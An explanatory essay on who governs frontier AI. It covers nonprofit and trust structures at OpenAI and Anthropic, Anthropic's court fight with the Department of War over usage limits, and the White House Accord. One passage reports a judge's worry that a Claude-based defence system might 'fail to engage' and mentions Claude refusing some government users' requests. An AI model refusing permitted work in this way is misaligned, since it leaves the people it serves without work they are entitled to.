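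The two kinds of state are more alike in how they treat foreigners. A Brazilian has no vote in the United States or China. She has more ways to influence the US government, through American courts, newspapers and sympathetic voters, but the Marshall Islands' failed lawsuit over nuclear disarmament shows how little these can achieve. The Chinese government would have a better claim to act for other countries if it let an international body limit China's AI as well as everyone else's.

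### Has anyone asked the rest of humanity?

No company or state has humanity's permission to seek a decisive advantage. Hundreds of millions of people use companies' chatbots, but someone who pays for one to help with her tax return hasn't agreed to a risk of war or loss of control, and people who never use AI would bear the same risk. Governments can consent for their citizens by treaty, but no treaty authorises anyone to build superintelligence.

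An emergency can justify acting for people without their permission, but only if there is no time to ask and the rescue doesn't endanger everybody else. A passer-by who pulls a drowning stranger from a river can meet both conditions. A careful AI developer might claim a similar right if a reckless one were about to build something terrible. But OpenAI's founders were already discussing who should control general AI in 2015, so there has been time to ask, and racing endangers the people the developer hopes to save.

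This objection becomes stronger as a developer's decision exposes more people to serious risks they can't refuse, so it applies with most force to seeking a decisive advantage. It doesn't rule out all AI development, since inventing low-risk software such as the spreadsheet didn't require humanity's permission.

### What holds companies to their missions

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Almost all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board. They may have been wrong about Altman, but the episode showed that legal control of a company gives a board little power if staff and investors won't accept its decisions.

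In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan the following May, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and the nonprofit, now a foundation, can appoint and remove its directors. The attorneys general also required those directors to put the mission ahead of shareholders' returns in decisions about safety and security. The rule is strong as written, but nearly the same people sat on both boards when the change took effect, so the foundation's directors were mostly supervising themselves.

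Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity he helped to fund. In May 2026 a jury found that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted the finding, so the verdict didn't settle whether OpenAI had kept to its mission. Musk was poorly placed to defend that mission anyway, because he owned a competitor. But few other people could have brought the case, since the general public usually has no right to sue a charity for neglecting its purpose. The two attorneys general are therefore the main outside check on OpenAI.

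Anthropic relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees who own no shares in the company and can choose a majority of its board. This protects against greed better than a board elected by shareholders. However, Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. As far as is publicly known, the trustees have never overruled Anthropic's management, so it is hard to say what would happen if they tried.

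Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its stock market listing in November 2026 brought in many new owners. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) reports that the listing raised $81.3 billion. Under Delaware law, shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue over its public purpose if they hold $2 million of its shares. This lets many more investors sue, but an investor is more likely to complain that a company is sacrificing profit for its mission than the reverse.

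### Anthropic against the Department of War

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

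Amodei told the department that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. This was mainly a technical judgment, and Anthropic was well placed to make it. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. Anthropic may be right, but legislators normally decide whether the law is out of date.

The department's best argument is that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the armed forces fight. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates uncertainty about military operations when it reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said Anthropic had expected officers to call it in real time if they needed an exception. If that is accurate, it was a bad proposal, because an officer under missile attack can't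 wait for a company's approval.

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree and threatened it with two nearly opposite penalties: labeling the company a supply chain risk and shutting it out, or using the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude because it was essential to national security. Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do business with the company. The formal supply chain risk designation came on March 3. A day later, Michael, who had written the memorandum justifying it, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

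#### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the department broke with Anthropic. OpenAI accepted all lawful uses, but said the contract was consistent with the same two limits and that its own safeguards would help enforce them. After critics objected, OpenAI added explicit wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans.

Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. He was criticising a competitor that had just taken his customer, so outsiders have reason to want more evidence before accepting his view. Still, OpenAI's willingness to sign made Anthropic's refusal much less of a problem for the department. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic that employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google filed in their personal capacities.

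#### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, which sued in two courts on March 9. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26 while the case continued. On April 8, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference during a war. The two courts also reached opposite final rulings.

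| | California district court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the department, 2–1, September 25 |
| Main reason | The government was punishing criticism and had no evidence of likely sabotage | Restrictions built into a model can be a risk even without bad intent |

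Both rulings can stand, because the appeals court did not dispute Lin's reading of the statute before her, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. The judges disagreed more sharply about why the government had acted. Lin thought that neither Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic's services nor Michael's friendly email made sense if they feared sabotage. She held that the department could choose another supplier but that the government could not punish Anthropic for its opinions. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the appeals court's majority, held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy.

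Katsas feared that a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. His evidence included Claude's refusal of some requests from government users. The agency Lin described, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. The limits on the department's own version existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the department used the model. The majority's concern is therefore more convincing for models Anthropic might train in future than for the one the department already had.

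Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a national security threat. That danger is serious because the law's penalties could silence companies with sensible reasons to refuse.

The appeals ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, while Lin's ruling bars the wider government ban. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not announced a decision by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that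 favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Michael described a broader disagreement than the one in the court record. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him saying on November 20 that Anthropic forbids using Claude for battlefield management and weapons development. By Lin's account, Anthropic had refused only two uses, and its terms for the department already allowed offensive cyber operations. The military also reportedly used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model was too dangerous to rely on.

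#### A refusal or a veto?

The government has a better claim than a company to decide when the country uses force, and Amodei said so. But its right to command soldiers doesn't entitle it to a supplier's product on whatever terms it chooses. If Congress wants the armed forces to have autonomous weapons, it can pay another company or hire engineers to build them.

Anthropic's case for refusing would be weaker if the company were further ahead. Hegseth told it that he had many other suppliers, so its refusal left the final decision with him. If the country's defence depended on a system that only one company could build, that company's terms of service would work much like a law nobody had voted for. A company that seeks a decisive lead is therefore seeking a position in which its moral views would count for far more than other people's.

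The same lead would give the government a stronger reason to take control. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a Trump-aligned think tank used Anthropic's warnings about frontier AI to support the Pentagon in its dispute with the company. If Anthropic tells the public that its technology may decide the fate of nations, it can't easily expect the state to treat it as an ordinary supplier.

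### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, four days after the appeals ruling, Amodei joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The other signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg, Brockman, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Musk. They agreed that each company would have:

1. internal controls on dangerous capabilities and on models that break into systems
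2. an internal team to check that the controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board to oversee the rest.

The signatories of the White House AI accord said they wanted a positive future for "the American people and the world", according to *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) points out that it creates no new legal duties. It also provides for no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so a company could choose a friendly auditor and an easy test without breaching it.

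*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had already described how outside evaluators might lose their independence. Evaluators who work beside company engineers earning five times as much will eventually apply for jobs at the company, while evaluators whom the company pays just as well depend on it for their income. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron. Ordinary company auditors also take money from the firms they examine, but they and bank supervisors have legal backing that the accord's auditors lack.

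The accord left companies and government in an odd position, because Amodei had spent September asking for legal limits on his own industry while an elected president preferred to let the industry police itself. Trump told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*. He still signed a statement that it might eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law.

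Companies have not always wanted more supervision, though. In June, Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government early access to their models. The final version cut the voluntary review period from 90 days to 30, which Politico, quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), called the industry's latest victory. OpenAI's Chris Lehane responded by calling for safety rules from "democratic institutions", according to the Associated Press' *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models* (2026). But the framework for these reviews was confidential, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it. Citizens can't judge whether their government is checking companies properly without knowing what it checks.

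Trump had the authority to let the companies police themselves, but his choice doesn't give them a public mandate. They are still making decisions that Amodei himself says they shouldn't make alone, because the government has largely declined to make them.

### When companies and governments merge

The comparison between companies and states is less clear when the same people act for both. The day after the accord, Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a panel to identify future military technology and recommend ways to keep America's advantage. The panel's leaders work under Michael. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) names them as Musk, the former House speaker Newt Gingrich, and Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril.

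Musk and Luckey know a lot about building rockets, satellites and drones, so the department has good reason to ask for their advice, but their companies could also profit from it. MITRE, the nonprofit contractor running the project, said companies submitting ideas would gain no advantage in government purchasing. Even without special treatment, though, someone who helps decide what the military needs could profit if his company already makes it.

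Three watchdog groups sued on November 2 under a law that requires many federal advisory committees to hold open meetings and have balanced membership. On November 23, Judge Amy Berman Jackson described the panel's work as "entirely opaque" and ordered that its records be preserved. She has not yet ruled on whether the panel is breaking the law.

Authoritarian states can merge with companies more completely than democracies can. The Chinese Communist Party has branches inside large private firms, and Chinese law requires companies to assist the intelligence services. A Chinese developer that refused the army, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon, could not expect a judge to rule that the government had punished it for its opinions. Authoritarian governments also invest in companies abroad. In 2025 the sovereign wealth fund of Qatar, a monarchy, bought shares in Anthropic, which says democracies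 must lead.

Cooperation between companies and states can improve accountability. The Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it, and the vetting for Anthropic's security clearance took 18 months. But cooperation can also make blame hard to assign. If a commander relies on an AI system that picks the wrong target, the company can say it never saw how the military used its model, and the military can say the model behaved unpredictably. Both could be telling the truth. Anthropic can't read the department's prompts, and Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" in May, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If the contract is secret, voters and shareholders can't find out who promised what.

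Dependence also makes each side a weaker check on the other. Officials who need a company's model will hesitate to punish it for an accident, and a company that depends on military contracts will hesitate to refuse an order. Anthropic could refuse because it had many other customers, although it told the court that the penalties could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Congress could reduce this problem by deciding for itself when the armed forces may use autonomous weapons or AI surveillance, and publishing the rules. Every supplier would then work under the same limits, and a change of contractor or defence secretary would not remove them.
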